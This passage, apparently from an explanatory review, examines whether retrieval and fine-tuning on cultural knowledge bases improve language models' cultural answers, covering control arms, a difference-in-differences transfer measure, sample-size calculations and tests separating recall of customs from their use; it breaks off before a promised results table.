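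### More stereotyped answers after a web search

The same paper tests stereotyping with about 4,600 questions. A typical question describes someone as "a fighter" and asks whether the person is Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The model may also write a question mark if it is unsure, and only that answer counts as correct, because nationality can't be inferred from the description.

Gemini without lookup did best of all. With web search it chose the stereotyped nationality more often, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that web pages can present stereotypes as facts, which the model then affirms. Search results may also make a model more willing to answer in general. A model that guessed among the four nationalities instead of writing a question mark would pick the stereotyped one about a quarter of the time, even if its associations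 with Albanians had not changed.

The knowledge base did much less harm than web search, which is surprising because it included SeeGULL's list of stereotypes and the test comes from the same line of work as SeeGULL. Across the three models, answers avoided stereotypes slightly better with one version of the knowledge base than with no lookup. This may be because every SeeGULL entry begins with the words "One stereotype of", which marks the claim as a stereotype, while a web page usually has no such label. Web search made Gemini better at cultural questions but worse at avoiding stereotypes, so a developer who had measured only accuracy would have missed the harm.

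### What people thought of the stories

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tested whether lookup improves longer texts. They turned five BLEnD questions and five NormAd questions into requests for a story. For instance, the question about fruit became a request for a story about people eating fruit in a given country. Gemini wrote stories for ten countries with no lookup, with the knowledge base and with web search. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. Each person rated 30 stories, for 2,700 ratings in all.

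The three methods did not differ significantly in performance (p = 0.827), and there was no sign that any method worked better for some countries than for others (p = 0.651).

The study had a null result even though it was large enough to have at least a 99.8% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.2, under the researchers' assumptions. The effect size f is the standard deviation of the three methods' true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If individual ratings typically vary by one point, an f of 0.2 could mean a gap of about half a point between the best and worst methods. The study could still have missed a smaller gap. Web search sometimes led Gemini to write a summary of the subject instead of a story, and raters marked the summaries down. This may have hurt web search's ratings, but it doesn't explain why the knowledge base failed to help.

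The researchers conclude that there are two kinds of cultural awareness: knowing facts about a culture, which multiple-choice tests measure, and cultural fluency, which is the ability to write and speak like someone who has lived in the culture. Their sample stories about a Mexican family meal make the distinction plausible. With the knowledge base, Gemini added carne asada, guacamole and a guessing game, and with web search it added enchiladas verdes and pozole. But all three stories, including the one written without lookup, feature a teenager named Sofia, a relative named Miguel, a lot of laughter and a sunset. The stories were supposed to show guests behaving in a socially acceptable way, but none of them explains much about good manners at a Mexican table.

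Still, the experiment doesn't establish that fluency is a separate ability. The story requests differ from the multiple-choice questions in several ways, and most of the requests don't require any particular fact. Someone can write a good story about eating fruit in China without knowing which fruit is most popular there. The knowledge base had also barely helped on BLEnD, so it's not clear that it could have helped much with the stories.

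### CCKG and MANGO in the prompt

Tonga and colleagues found a clearer benefit for stories, but not for multiple-choice questions. They tested 12 open models, with at most 9 billion parameters, on questions about everyday life in 11 Indonesian provinces (IndoCulture) and 13 Arab countries (ArabCulture). They added to each question either five assertions from MANGO, five assertions from CCKG or one CCKG chain, chosen by similarity of meaning. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the questions in English.

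| Added to the prompt | IndoCulture | ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|
| MANGO assertions | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| CCKG assertions in English | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| CCKG chain in English | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| CCKG assertions in Indonesian or Arabic | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| CCKG chain in Indonesian or Arabic | +1.2 | −1.2 |

These averages conceal large differences between models. Each question has three options, and half the models scored within two points of chance on ArabCulture before the researchers added any facts. Among the others, Qwen2.5 7B gained 10.3 points from the Arabic assertions, while the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.4 and 12.1. A few unhelpful facts are unlikely to cause losses that large. When Tonga and colleagues had the three instruction-tuned models reason step by step, with no added facts, all of them fell to about 34%, close to chance. These models may therefore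 have had trouble with any change to the format, whatever the added text was about.

The three instruction-tuned models wrote stories in English about 25 everyday subjects in China, Indonesia and Egypt. Two raters scored each story from 1 to 10. The table shows the cultural relevance scores, averaged over the three models.

| Cultural relevance of stories | China | Indonesia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
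| Nothing added | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| MANGO assertions | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| CCKG chain | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

The chains raised cultural relevance for every model in every country, by 1.1 points on average, while MANGO raised it by only 0.2. The two raters agreed fairly well on relevance, with a correlation of 0.72. Results for stories in the national languages were more mixed.

Stories probably improved more than test scores partly because CCKG covered their subjects better. Tonga and colleagues drew the story subjects from the same list of 65 that they had used to build CCKG, so a suitable chain was usually available. By contrast, ArabCulture's questions cover 13 countries, and Egypt is the only Arab country in CCKG. IndoCulture's questions are about individual provinces, but CCKG represents Indonesia as a single culture.

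The two tasks also differ in how specific the knowledge must be. A multiple-choice question usually depends on one fact, and related facts may not help, while almost any accurate local detail helps a story. A chain about buying nasi uduk at a street stall can improve a story about an Indonesian breakfast, but it doesn't contain the answer to a question about what people eat in a province where nasi uduk is uncommon.

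A chain also provides a plot, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones writing the stories, had already laid out who does what and in which order. The stories' coherence scores also rose by about 0.6 points, which suggests that the small models benefited from the outline as well as the cultural content. This could also explain why Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues saw no improvement, since their knowledge base, like MANGO, contained mostly isolated facts and descriptions. However, Tonga and colleagues didn't test CCKG's single assertions on the story task, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from the sequence of steps or the better match to the subject.

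### When added facts make answers worse

Adding too little cultural knowledge to a prompt can make a model less accurate than adding none. For *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 pieces of knowledge about Chinese and Spanish culture and generated questions from them. They added zero, one, two or three pieces to the prompt. Accuracy fell with a small amount of added knowledge and rose above the starting level only once the prompt contained enough relevant knowledge. The amount required differed between models.

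A possible reason is that a model treats whatever is in the prompt as central to the question. If someone asks whether to bring wine to a dinner in Spain, and the search finds only a true entry about how late Spaniards eat, a model might base its answer on the time of the meal and leave out what it learned about gifts in training. The NormAd errors with entries about the right country but the wrong situation fit this explanation.

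Searching in a culture's own language doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *CORAL*, Lee, Song and Kang (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, passages from Wikipedia in 13 languages and tested it on BLEnD. They grouped the cultures by how much digital text exists in their languages, and Sundanese, spoken in West Java, is in the low-resource group.

| BLEnD accuracy (%) | Low-resource | Middle | High-resource |
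|---|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 55.7 | 63.1 | 69.3 |
| Only the culture's own-language Wikipedia | 51.9 | 60.8 | 67.4 |
| All 13 Wikipedias | 56.6 | 65.9 | 69.8 |
| CORAL | 61.8 | 70.4 | 72.8 |

In CORAL, a much larger model first chooses which Wikipedias to search. For a question about West Java, it often picks the Indonesian edition as well as the Sundanese one. It then gives each passage scores from 0 to 5 for relevance, usefulness, specificity and fit with the cultural context, and combines them as

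total = relevance + ½ (usefulness + specificity + fit).

It discards any passage with a total score below 6 or any individual score below 2. If the remaining passages aren't sufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again.

CORAL helped all three groups and reduced the high-resource group's lead over the low-resource group from 13.6 points to about 11, though only to 13.0 when a different large model controlled the search. Some of the improvement may come from the large model's own cultural knowledge, because the model can add local details when it rewrites a query. In a sample of rewritten queries, more than half were narrower than the originals, often because the model had added missing context.

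*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on an extended version of BLEnD. One team found that lookup improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes made answers about the UK and the United States worse, which would narrow the regional gap partly by giving Western users worse answers. The team that won the short-answer contest combined lookup with GPT-5.2 and averaged 59.5% on the newly added regions, the same as the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no lookup. The winner did better in Basque (56.4% against 46.0%) and worse in Singaporean Tamil (51.0% against 65.2%). The tie shows that a sophisticated lookup system can fail to beat a simple prompt, but not that lookup had no effect, since the two systems used different models.

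### Lookup and training with the same material

Looking facts up works very well when the collection being searched contains the answer. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested a small model on multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture. The model's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.4% when it could look up passages from Spanish Wikipedia. The questions had come from those same articles, so the collection contained every answer.

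When Poulenard and colleagues replaced the passages with short triples (subject, relation, object), simple lookup reached only 75.6%. The triples had lost details the questions required. A cultural knowledge base of short assertions could have the same weakness, even if it started from good sources. But passages take a lot of computation. They took up about 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, and the model has to process them each time.

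Training seems a poor way to add facts like these. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports that further training on plain text did little to help models answer questions that combine several facts, including facts about 2024 events that were new to the models. Lookup was more useful when a question required outside knowledge.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare lookup and training more directly for culture in *NORMCRAFT*, and lookup does badly. They wrote 1,290 everyday scenarios based on 610 social norms from 124 countries and regions. Qwen3.5 4B either looked up the norms behind these scenarios or was fine-tuned on the scenarios, paired with answers from a stronger model that had seen the norms. On two sets of advice questions, SafeWorld and CultureBank, a judge model checked whether each answer included at least one relevant norm.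 The last column shows accuracy on multiple-choice social studies questions.

| Qwen3.5 4B (%) | SafeWorld | CultureBank | Social studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 52.4 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| Lookup by keywords | 50.9 | 45.3 | 93.9 |
| Lookup by meaning | 49.1 | 50.1 | 93.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.8 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Norms from a second, trained model | 76.8 | 81.6 | 97.7 |

The collection had about five norms per country, so it probably lacked the norms that most questions required. The lookup fetched the nearest norms anyway, and on CultureBank the model may have based its answers on them instead of on what it had learned in training. The Latin American test was the reverse, which suggests that coverage matters more than the search method.

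Fine-tuning can't have supplied many of the missing norms either, since it used the same 610. It more likely taught the model to mention norms at all and to keep to relevant ones. On CultureBank, it doubled the share of an answer's claims that matched the reference, from 17.2% to 34.9%, while lookup lowered this share slightly. The SafeWorld gain is less certain. When two people scored answers to 50 of the questions, they put the fine-tuned model at 55% and the original at 51%. The fine-tuned model also lost more than ten points on the multiple-choice questions, a loss that lookup avoided.

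The smaller model scored highest when the researchers trained a larger model, Qwen3.5 9B, to write down the norms that apply to a situation and put these in the smaller model's prompt. But the smaller model already scored 72.7% on SafeWorld when the 9B model had no cultural training, and training the 9B model raised this only to 76.8%. Letting the untrained 9B model look up norms in the collection before writing lowered the score to between 66% and 68%, so its own knowledge was more useful than the nearest entries in the collection.

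## How can an experiment show that the cultural facts caused the gain?

Training a model on cultural assertions also gives it practice at predicting text, using the answer format and working in the language, and any of these can raise its score on a cultural test. To separate these effects from the effect of the facts, researchers need a control arm, which is a copy of the model trained in the same way on other text. Bhatia and Shwartz's test of GD-COMET did not have one. A single control arm rules out only some of the other explanations.

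| Rival explanation of a higher score | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| More training of any kind | A control arm trained on the same amount of non-cultural text |
| Practice with the format of the answers | A control arm trained on the same assertions with their countries shuffled |
| Better command of the language | A control arm trained on general text in the same language |
| Test questions, or close copies, in the training text | Questions about facts that the knowledge base doesn't cover |
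| Chance | Several training runs per arm, compared question by question |

Shuffling is the strictest of these comparisons. A program swaps the names of cultures throughout the collection, so that CANDLE's sentence about brides wearing red at a traditional Chinese wedding now describes a German one. The shuffled text has the same length, topics and style as the original and nearly the same words, but it no longer links customs to the right countries. If a model trained on the shuffled sentences scores as well on questions about China as one trained on the original sentences, that link didn't cause the gain.

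The shuffled arm isn't neutral. A few of its sentences stay true by accident, since people drive on the right in both Germany and France, but many are false and can make the model worse. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) describes a similar effect in prompts. When a language model answered survey questions in place of real Europeans, its answers fit the respondents worse if the prompt named the wrong country than if it named none. Naming the wrong country also didn't clearly make the answers fit that country better. If the model trained on true assertions beats the one trained on shuffled assertions, the true ones may have helped, the false ones may have hurt, or both. A second control arm trained on neutral text would show which.

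### When random facts worked as well as the right ones

An early warning came from tests of systems that add facts to a text while a model is being fine-tuned on a task. A program finds the names in each sentence, looks them up in a knowledge base and passes the matching entries to the model. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, replaced the matching entries with randomly chosen ones, and in some experiments with random numbers. They kept everything else the same and ran each version five times. The table shows four of their results as F1 scores. The first column gives scores from earlier papers for a comparable model without the added knowledge.

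| System and task | No added knowledge | Matched facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, classifying names by type | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KeBioLM, finding diseases | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | not listed |

Judging by the control, the medical facts themselves contributed only about 0.1 of the 1.5 points that K-BERT gained between the first two columns, which is less than the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 datasets, with differences between matched and random facts mostly below one point. They suspect that the extra material works like data augmentation, in which developers alter training examples slightly so that a model relies less on their exact form.

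*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) had reported something similar for commonsense questions. The researchers trained the models with an intact knowledge base and corrupted it only afterwards. Accuracy stayed high even after extensive corruption, so the models evidently didn't depend much on the content of the facts they looked up.

These results don't refute knowledge injection during pretraining, because Fu and colleagues varied only the facts that the models received during fine-tuning. ERNIE and LUKE had already learned from text with linked names during pretraining. The versions with matched facts, random facts and random numbers all share any benefit from this, so comparing them can't detect it. That earlier training might even explain most of ERNIE's lead over the model without added knowledge. Fu and colleagues say that injection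 during pretraining has had some success, and GD-COMET's training on CANDLE is closer to that than to injection during fine-tuning.

The choice of task also matters. A model can often recognize a disease name from the rest of the sentence, without any facts about the disease, but it can't infer the colour of a bride's dress from a question unless the question reveals it.

Fu and colleagues found that the advantage of matched facts tended to shrink as they added more facts per name, and they concluded that the models couldn't pick out the useful ones. So they replaced the detailed entries with only a name, its type and a broader concept, such as "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal". On FewRel, a test in which a model identifies how two things in a sentence are related, the model scored 87.34 with matched concepts and 83.43 with random ones.

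That 3.91-point gap exaggerates the benefit. The model scored 84.89 without any added knowledge, so the right concepts added 2.45 points and the wrong ones subtracted 1.46. On name classification, matched concepts beat random ones by only 0.38 points. The remedy may also work poorly for cultural knowledge. "Nasi uduk, rice dish, food" is short and clean, but it leaves out who eats the dish and when, which cultural questions are usually about.

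### Arabic cultural data against general Arabic

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) provide the most informative control arm for cultural training so far in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked whether cultural training helps a model understand proverbs and idioms, which people usually learn by living in a community. They mention an Egyptian television series in which a rich, westernized woman keeps getting proverbs wrong while her working-class cousin uses them fluently. The humor depends on the audience seeing her mistakes as a sign of distance from the culture.

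The researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA: ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B, which their developers built mainly for Arabic, and the multilingual Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model separately on each of five datasets. Two contained cultural knowledge, one from ArabCulture and the other from Palm, a larger collection, with its proverbs removed. Another two contained proverbs and poems, respectively, with explanations. The control was 980 exam questions about Arabic language and grammar. The proverb set had 800 examples, and the other three had 1,000 each.

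The training data paired each question with its right answer, or each expression with its explanation, and included no wrong options. The tests were multiple choice. They covered 198 proverbs and 150 Egyptian idioms, with two possible meanings each, and 180 cultural questions about six Arab countries, with three options each. The cultural questions come from the AraDiCE benchmark, and one is about well-known sweets in Qatar. The table shows the average change across the four models, in percentage points.

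| Trained on | Proverbs | Idioms | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture | −0.08 | +0.78 | −0.42 |
| Palm | −0.46 | +1.22 | +0.32 |
| Proverbs | 0.00 | +1.83 | −0.19 |
| Poems | +1.01 | +2.33 | 0.00 |
| General Arabic (control) | −0.84 | −2.39 | +2.41 |

Cultural training didn't reliably help with proverbs or idioms. All four 95% confidence intervals include zero, but they are too wide to rule out modest effects. For Palm and idioms, for instance, the interval runs from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 3.4.

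Only the control arm improved the cultural test scores of all four models over their untrained versions. Qwen gained 3.5 points, ALLaM 3.0, Llama 2.6 and Fanar 0.6. Compared with the control, training on Palm lowered the cultural score by about 2.1 points and training on ArabCulture lowered it by 2.8. Using all 3,482 ArabCulture examples instead of 1,000 still raised the average score by only 0.3 points over the untrained models.

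Attia and colleagues suggest that general competence in Arabic limits scores on this test more than cultural knowledge does. If they are right, a researcher who trains a model on Arabic cultural text and sees a two-point gain could easily attribute it to cultural knowledge when it came from the model's improved Arabic.

They caution that the control text isn't culturally neutral. Its exam questions were written in Arabic rather than translated, so they mention Arab life in passing. The experiment therefore compares text chosen for its cultural content with text that has some by accident. The control's format may also have given the models more useful practice, because an exam question with a short right answer looks more like an AraDiCE question than ArabCulture's unfinished scenarios do. Training on a shuffled version of ArabCulture and on general Arabic prose would help separate the effects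 of language and format.

The gain of 2.41 is also where a confidence interval matters most, but the paper doesn't give one. The two pooled effects on the same test that do have intervals are uncertain by about 1.5 points in either direction. If the control's gain is similarly uncertain, it is probably real. But the three runs behind each score differ only in the order of the answer options, so they show how much a model's answers depend on that order and don't measure how much the result would change if one trained the model again.

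Attia and colleagues attribute the poems' effect on idioms to a broader sensitivity to non-literal meaning, partly because the control arm's idiom scores fell. But the control was apparently tested on a longer version of the idiom test. The other arms were tested on 150 idioms, and eleven of the control's twelve scores don't match any whole number of right answers out of 150. All twelve match whole numbers out of 325. The control's fall of 2.39 points may therefore only mean that the added idioms are harder.

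Another reason the poems' gain is weak evidence is that it is the only one of eight pooled effects with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Its p-value is 0.021, so a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the poems had no effect. But with eight independent tests and no real effects, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time.

Much the same applies to the finding that Palm made the two Arabic-focused models worse at proverbs, by 3.7 and 3.0 points. Each loss was significant in only one of three runs. Five of the 72 single-run tests were significant, where chance alone would produce three or four. Attia and colleagues acknowledge this and rest their main conclusions on the pooled results.

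### Twelve examples from another country

Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, they used the ArabCulture questions and concluded that cultural knowledge of one Arab country transfers to others. They gave a model 12 examples from one country, either in the prompt or through DITTO, a training method that teaches a model to prefer the examples to its own answers. They then tested the model on questions from 13 Arab countries, and scores often rose in all of them.

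They also tried examples from the United States and from two Indonesian provinces, Aceh and Papua, which in effect serve as controls from unrelated cultures. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B with the examples in the prompt. With lettered options, the model sees three possible answers and chooses a letter. In the completion test, it sees only the beginning of the statement, and its answer is whichever of the three endings it gives the highest probability. Guessing would score about 33% on either test.

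| Source of the 12 examples | Lettered options (%) | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 32.9 |
| One Arab country (average of 13) | 69.3 | 35.8 |
| United States | 68.7 | 35.0 |
| Aceh | 69.1 | 34.2 |
| Papua | 71.1 | 34.5 |

Examples from Papua raised the score on Arab customs by 19 points, slightly more than Arab examples did on average. Almheiri and colleagues read this as evidence that cultural common sense transfers beyond the Arab world. They point out that seven of the 12 American examples either don't conflict with Arab values or aren't specific to the United States.

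Format practice is a simpler explanation. Both tests use the same statements about the same customs, so new knowledge of those customs should help with both, but the large gain appears only where the model must choose a letter. The DITTO results also point to format practice, since American examples raised the lettered score to 69.9% and Arab ones raised it to 69.2% on average. For ALLaM, Arab examples in the prompt lowered the lettered score from 69.9% to 55.0%, whereas Papuan ones raised it to 71.2%. Knowledge of Arab customs seems unlikely to make an Arabic-focused model 15 points worse at questions about those customs.

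Almheiri and colleagues also used a simple classifier to identify countries from Qwen2.5's internal activations. After they trained the model on examples from the United Arab Emirates, the classifier became better at recognizing that country, but its accuracy hardly changed for the others. Yet the model's scores rose for every country. They take this as a sign that targeted training can help more generally, but one would also expect it if the model had learned how to answer the questions.

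The detailed results do, however, give some evidence of a cultural effect. If the facts matter, a country's own examples should help it more than its neighbours' examples do. On the lettered questions they barely did, since averaging the published gains for Qwen2.5 gives 17.9 points with a country's own examples and 17.7 with those of the other twelve. On the completion test, a country's own examples added 4.8 points and the others' added 2.7. The country's own examples beat the average of the others in 12 of the 13 countries.

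This two-point difference is small compared with the headline gain, but it is much better evidence, because both sets of examples gave the model the same practice with the format and with Arabic. It still doesn't prove that the model learned customs, because twelve statements can't contain the answers to more than 200 held-out questions about a country, and statements about the same country may share writers, dialect words or topics. The completion scores are also close to chance.

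### Comparing covered and uncovered facts

The same logic gives a general measure of whether knowledge from a collection reached the model's answers. Divide the test into questions C, whose facts the knowledge base covers, and questions U, whose facts it doesn't. Let K be the model trained on the knowledge base and 0 the control arm. The transfer effect is

T = [Acc_K(C) − Acc_0(C)] − [Acc_K(U) − Acc_0(U)].

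The first bracket is the gain over the control arm on covered questions, and the second is the gain over the control arm on uncovered ones. If cultural training only made the model more fluent or better at choosing answer letters, both brackets would rise by similar amounts and T would be close to zero.

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) used it to estimate how much better a model predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. Since nobody can observe the same model with and without the training, the study measured how predictions changed for passages in a training batch and subtracted the change over the same period for passages the model never trained on.

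The subtraction is valid if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the training, an assumption known as parallel trends. The groups don't have to start at the same level. Random assignment, a stronger condition, makes the assumption true on average.

A ready-made knowledge base will often violate this condition. Suppose the covered questions are mostly about Japan and the uncovered ones about Mali, because people have written more about Japan. The model probably stored many Japanese customs during pretraining. Any training that makes it better at expressing what it has stored could help more with Japan than with Mali, so T would be positive even if the model had learned no new facts. Saturation can instead make T too low. If the control arm already gets 95% of the covered questions right, there is little room for a gain.

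The dialect results in Attia and colleagues' paper show how comparing unmatched groups can mislead. After cultural training, the models gained most on Mauritanian proverbs, although ArabCulture doesn't cover Mauritania. They lost most on Algerian, Sudanese and Libyan proverbs, although both cultural datasets cover those countries. With so few proverbs per dialect, this pattern could easily come from a few unusual proverbs rather than from any harm done by covering a country. Two Mauritanian proverbs account for 19 of the 30 improvements, because the same items were counted again for each model, dataset and run.

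Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random what the knowledge base covers. They could collect assertions about the same countries and subjects, write a test question for each, and toss a coin to decide which assertions go into training. Related assertions have to stay together, either all in training or all held out. If "tipping is uncommon in Japan" goes into training and "Japanese waiters may find a tip rude" is held out, training still partly covers the question about the waiter.

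Even then, T can be too low or too high. It can be too low because knowledge can spread from covered facts to uncovered ones. For example, a model that learns several rules about respect for elders in Korea may correctly guess another. This is a real benefit, but it raises the second bracket and so reduces T. T can be too high because training can make the model forget other customs, which lowers the second bracket. If scores rise two points on covered questions and fall two points on uncovered ones, T = 4, although a user who asks about both would be no better off. Researchers should therefore report both brackets as well as T.

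T also can't distinguish a model that applies a fact from one that has memorized a sentence. If the test questions repeat the assertions nearly word for word, or were in the training text, memorization alone will make T large. The covered questions should use new wording and, where possible, describe situations in which the model has to apply the custom.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, a team randomly selects 2,000 of 4,000 questions for a set of cultural assertions to cover. It trains one copy of a model on those assertions and a control copy on an equal amount of general text in the same language and format, then tests both copies on all 4,000 questions.

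| Invented accuracies (%) | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55 | 54 |
| Control arm | 58 | 57 |
| Trained on cultural assertions | 65 | 60 |

On the covered questions, the culturally trained model beats the original by 10 points. The control arm accounts for three of these, since it improved by that much without the cultural assertions. The remaining seven are the first bracket. The second bracket is 60 − 57 = 3, so

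T = 7 − 3 = 4 points.

The team would therefore credit four of the 10 points to the specific facts in the knowledge base. Another three points came with the cultural text but weren't tied to those facts. They might reflect facts that helped with related questions, or more practice with cultural subjects. A control arm trained on the shuffled assertions would help distinguish these two explanations.

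Whether T = 4 is convincing depends on the number of questions. Suppose each group has 2,000 questions, and on 20% of them exactly one of the two models, the culturally trained model or the control arm, is right. The standard error of T is then about 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 6.8. With 200 questions in each group, the interval would run from about −4.7 to 12.7, and the team could conclude very little from the same result.

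A team can work out in advance how many questions it needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. In its simplest form, the required number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With v = 1/9 and δ = 0.03, or three points, the formula gives about 969 questions.

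T is the difference between two such differences, each with its own error. Their variances add, so each group needs twice as many questions, about 1,940. Most cultural tests need more, because Miller's value of v is for questions scored by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which is less noisy than marking answers as right or wrong. With right-or-wrong marking and the 20% disagreement above, v is about 0.2, and detecting a transfer effect of three points takes about 3,500 covered and 3,500 uncovered questions.

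These figures assume that the questions are independent, but cultural questions often aren't. A benchmark may translate one question into ten languages or ask it about a dozen countries. Miller shows that the standard error on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, nearly doubles after accounting for each problem appearing in several languages. The required number of questions grows with the square of the standard error, so a similar correction could more than triple the number needed. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. *evalci* (2026) describes a public comparison of models in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

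Adding more questions doesn't remove the randomness of training, so the team should train each arm several times and calculate T separately for each pair of runs. In another invented example, three pairs give 2.5, 4.0 and 5.5. The average is 4, but the 95% interval based on those runs extends from 0.3 to 7.7. Five or ten pairs would narrow it considerably, which is usually affordable with small LoRA adapters.

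The team can also test its method before relying on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The earlier method that it adapts also included cases with a known effect. The team could train two control arms on the same general text and calculate T between them, which should be close to zero. It could also put the covered assertions into the control arm's prompt, which should give a large positive T. If it doesn't, the questions probably don't test the facts in the knowledge base, and a null result from training would be weak evidence that the model hadn't learned them.

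## Do current models lack the facts, or fail to use them?

A knowledge base is most useful to a model that lacks the facts it supplies. One sentence about a custom could change a model's answers if the custom was missing from its training data. But if the model has stored the custom and fails to apply it to the user's situation, training on that sentence again will probably change little. A reminder in the prompt might still help, as might training on examples that apply the custom. To choose between these remedies, researchers have to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it uses it.

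### Four tests of one custom

Taarof is the Persian system of ritual politeness. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a typical case in which a guest refuses a host's first two offers of food and accepts only the third. The table lists four ways to test a model's grasp of this, ordered from most to least similar to a sentence about taarof that the model might have read in training.

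| Test | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Recognize or state the fact | Which of these four descriptions fits taarof? |
| Explanation | Say in its own words what the custom means | Why does a hungry guest say no? |
| Judgement | Decide whether someone in a new scene follows the custom | A guest takes the rice as soon as his host offers it. Did he follow Persian tradition? |
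| Unprompted use | Take the custom into account when nobody mentions it | A user writes that a visitor from Tehran has just turned down tea, and asks what they could talk about while she drinks her own |

In the last example, a good answer would suggest offering the tea again. It should also acknowledge that Iranians differ and that the visitor's refusal may be sincere.

If a model can define taarof but doesn't think of the tea, it seems to have the fact and fail to use it. That conclusion holds only if both tests depend on the same fact and the model passed the easier one by knowing the answer, not by guessing. Several 2026 studies report a gap between knowing facts and using them, but not all meet these conditions.

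### Recognizing a custom and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared recall with explanation on the same questions. Igbo has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. Native speakers and linguists checked the 296 questions, which cover family life, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and manners. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces.

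Eight models answered each question in two forms. The multiple-choice form offered four answers, and the wrong ones included Western customs, customs of other ethnic groups and generalizations about Africa. The open form asked for an explanation of two to four sentences. A native-speaking linguist graded the explanations for 59 of the questions, which the models had answered in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two.

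On those 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o mini were 87.0% and 2.3%. Each of the other six models gave fully correct explanations at most 4.5% of the time.

Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language, and that multiple choice hides this because a model can find the answer by matching patterns. Some of the wrong options look easy to rule out. For example, one proverb means that people share resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family, and a wrong option says that resources must be divided into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject this as an unlikely meaning for a traditional proverb without having seen the proverb. Showing a model the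 four options without the question would measure how much such clues help. If it still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, the 97.2% would be weak evidence of its knowledge.

But two results suggest that the models had some knowledge they didn't use. The linguist scored the accuracy of each explanation from 0 to 2, and Gemini's average rose from 0.24 when everything was in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. Changing the language of a question doesn't teach a model anything, so the English answers must have understated what Gemini knew. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.8 points on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt told it to act as a professor from the region. That role contains no facts about Igbo customs, and Uzor and colleagues suggest that it made the model answer more carefully.

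The grading is a weakness. The linguist also scored how rich each explanation was, but gave all 1,415 answers the same score for richness as for accuracy, so the second score adds no information. Gemini graded the other models' explanations much more leniently than the linguist did. Uzor and colleagues see this as a failure of automated grading, but acknowledge that they can't rule out bias with only one human rater. A second linguist's scores might change the 26.0% considerably, but probably not enough to close the 71-point gap.

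The study is from October 2026, but it used GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out in early 2025. Their developers have replaced both several times, so a current model may explain many more of these customs correctly.

### Judging a new scene

Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested recall and judgement in Persian, using 315 questions they wrote from their own experience of Iranian society. A hundred are multiple-choice questions about facts, such as which fruit is a symbol on the table at Yalda night, a winter festival (the pomegranate). Another 53 describe a situation and ask why someone in it behaved as they did. The remaining 162 are yes-or-no questions in pairs. In one pair, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering. Everyone younger stands up in the first version, and everyone greets her warmly from their seats in the second. The model must say whether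 they followed Persian tradition.

The table shows results for four of the seven models and the average for all seven. The last column averages the two before it, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50.

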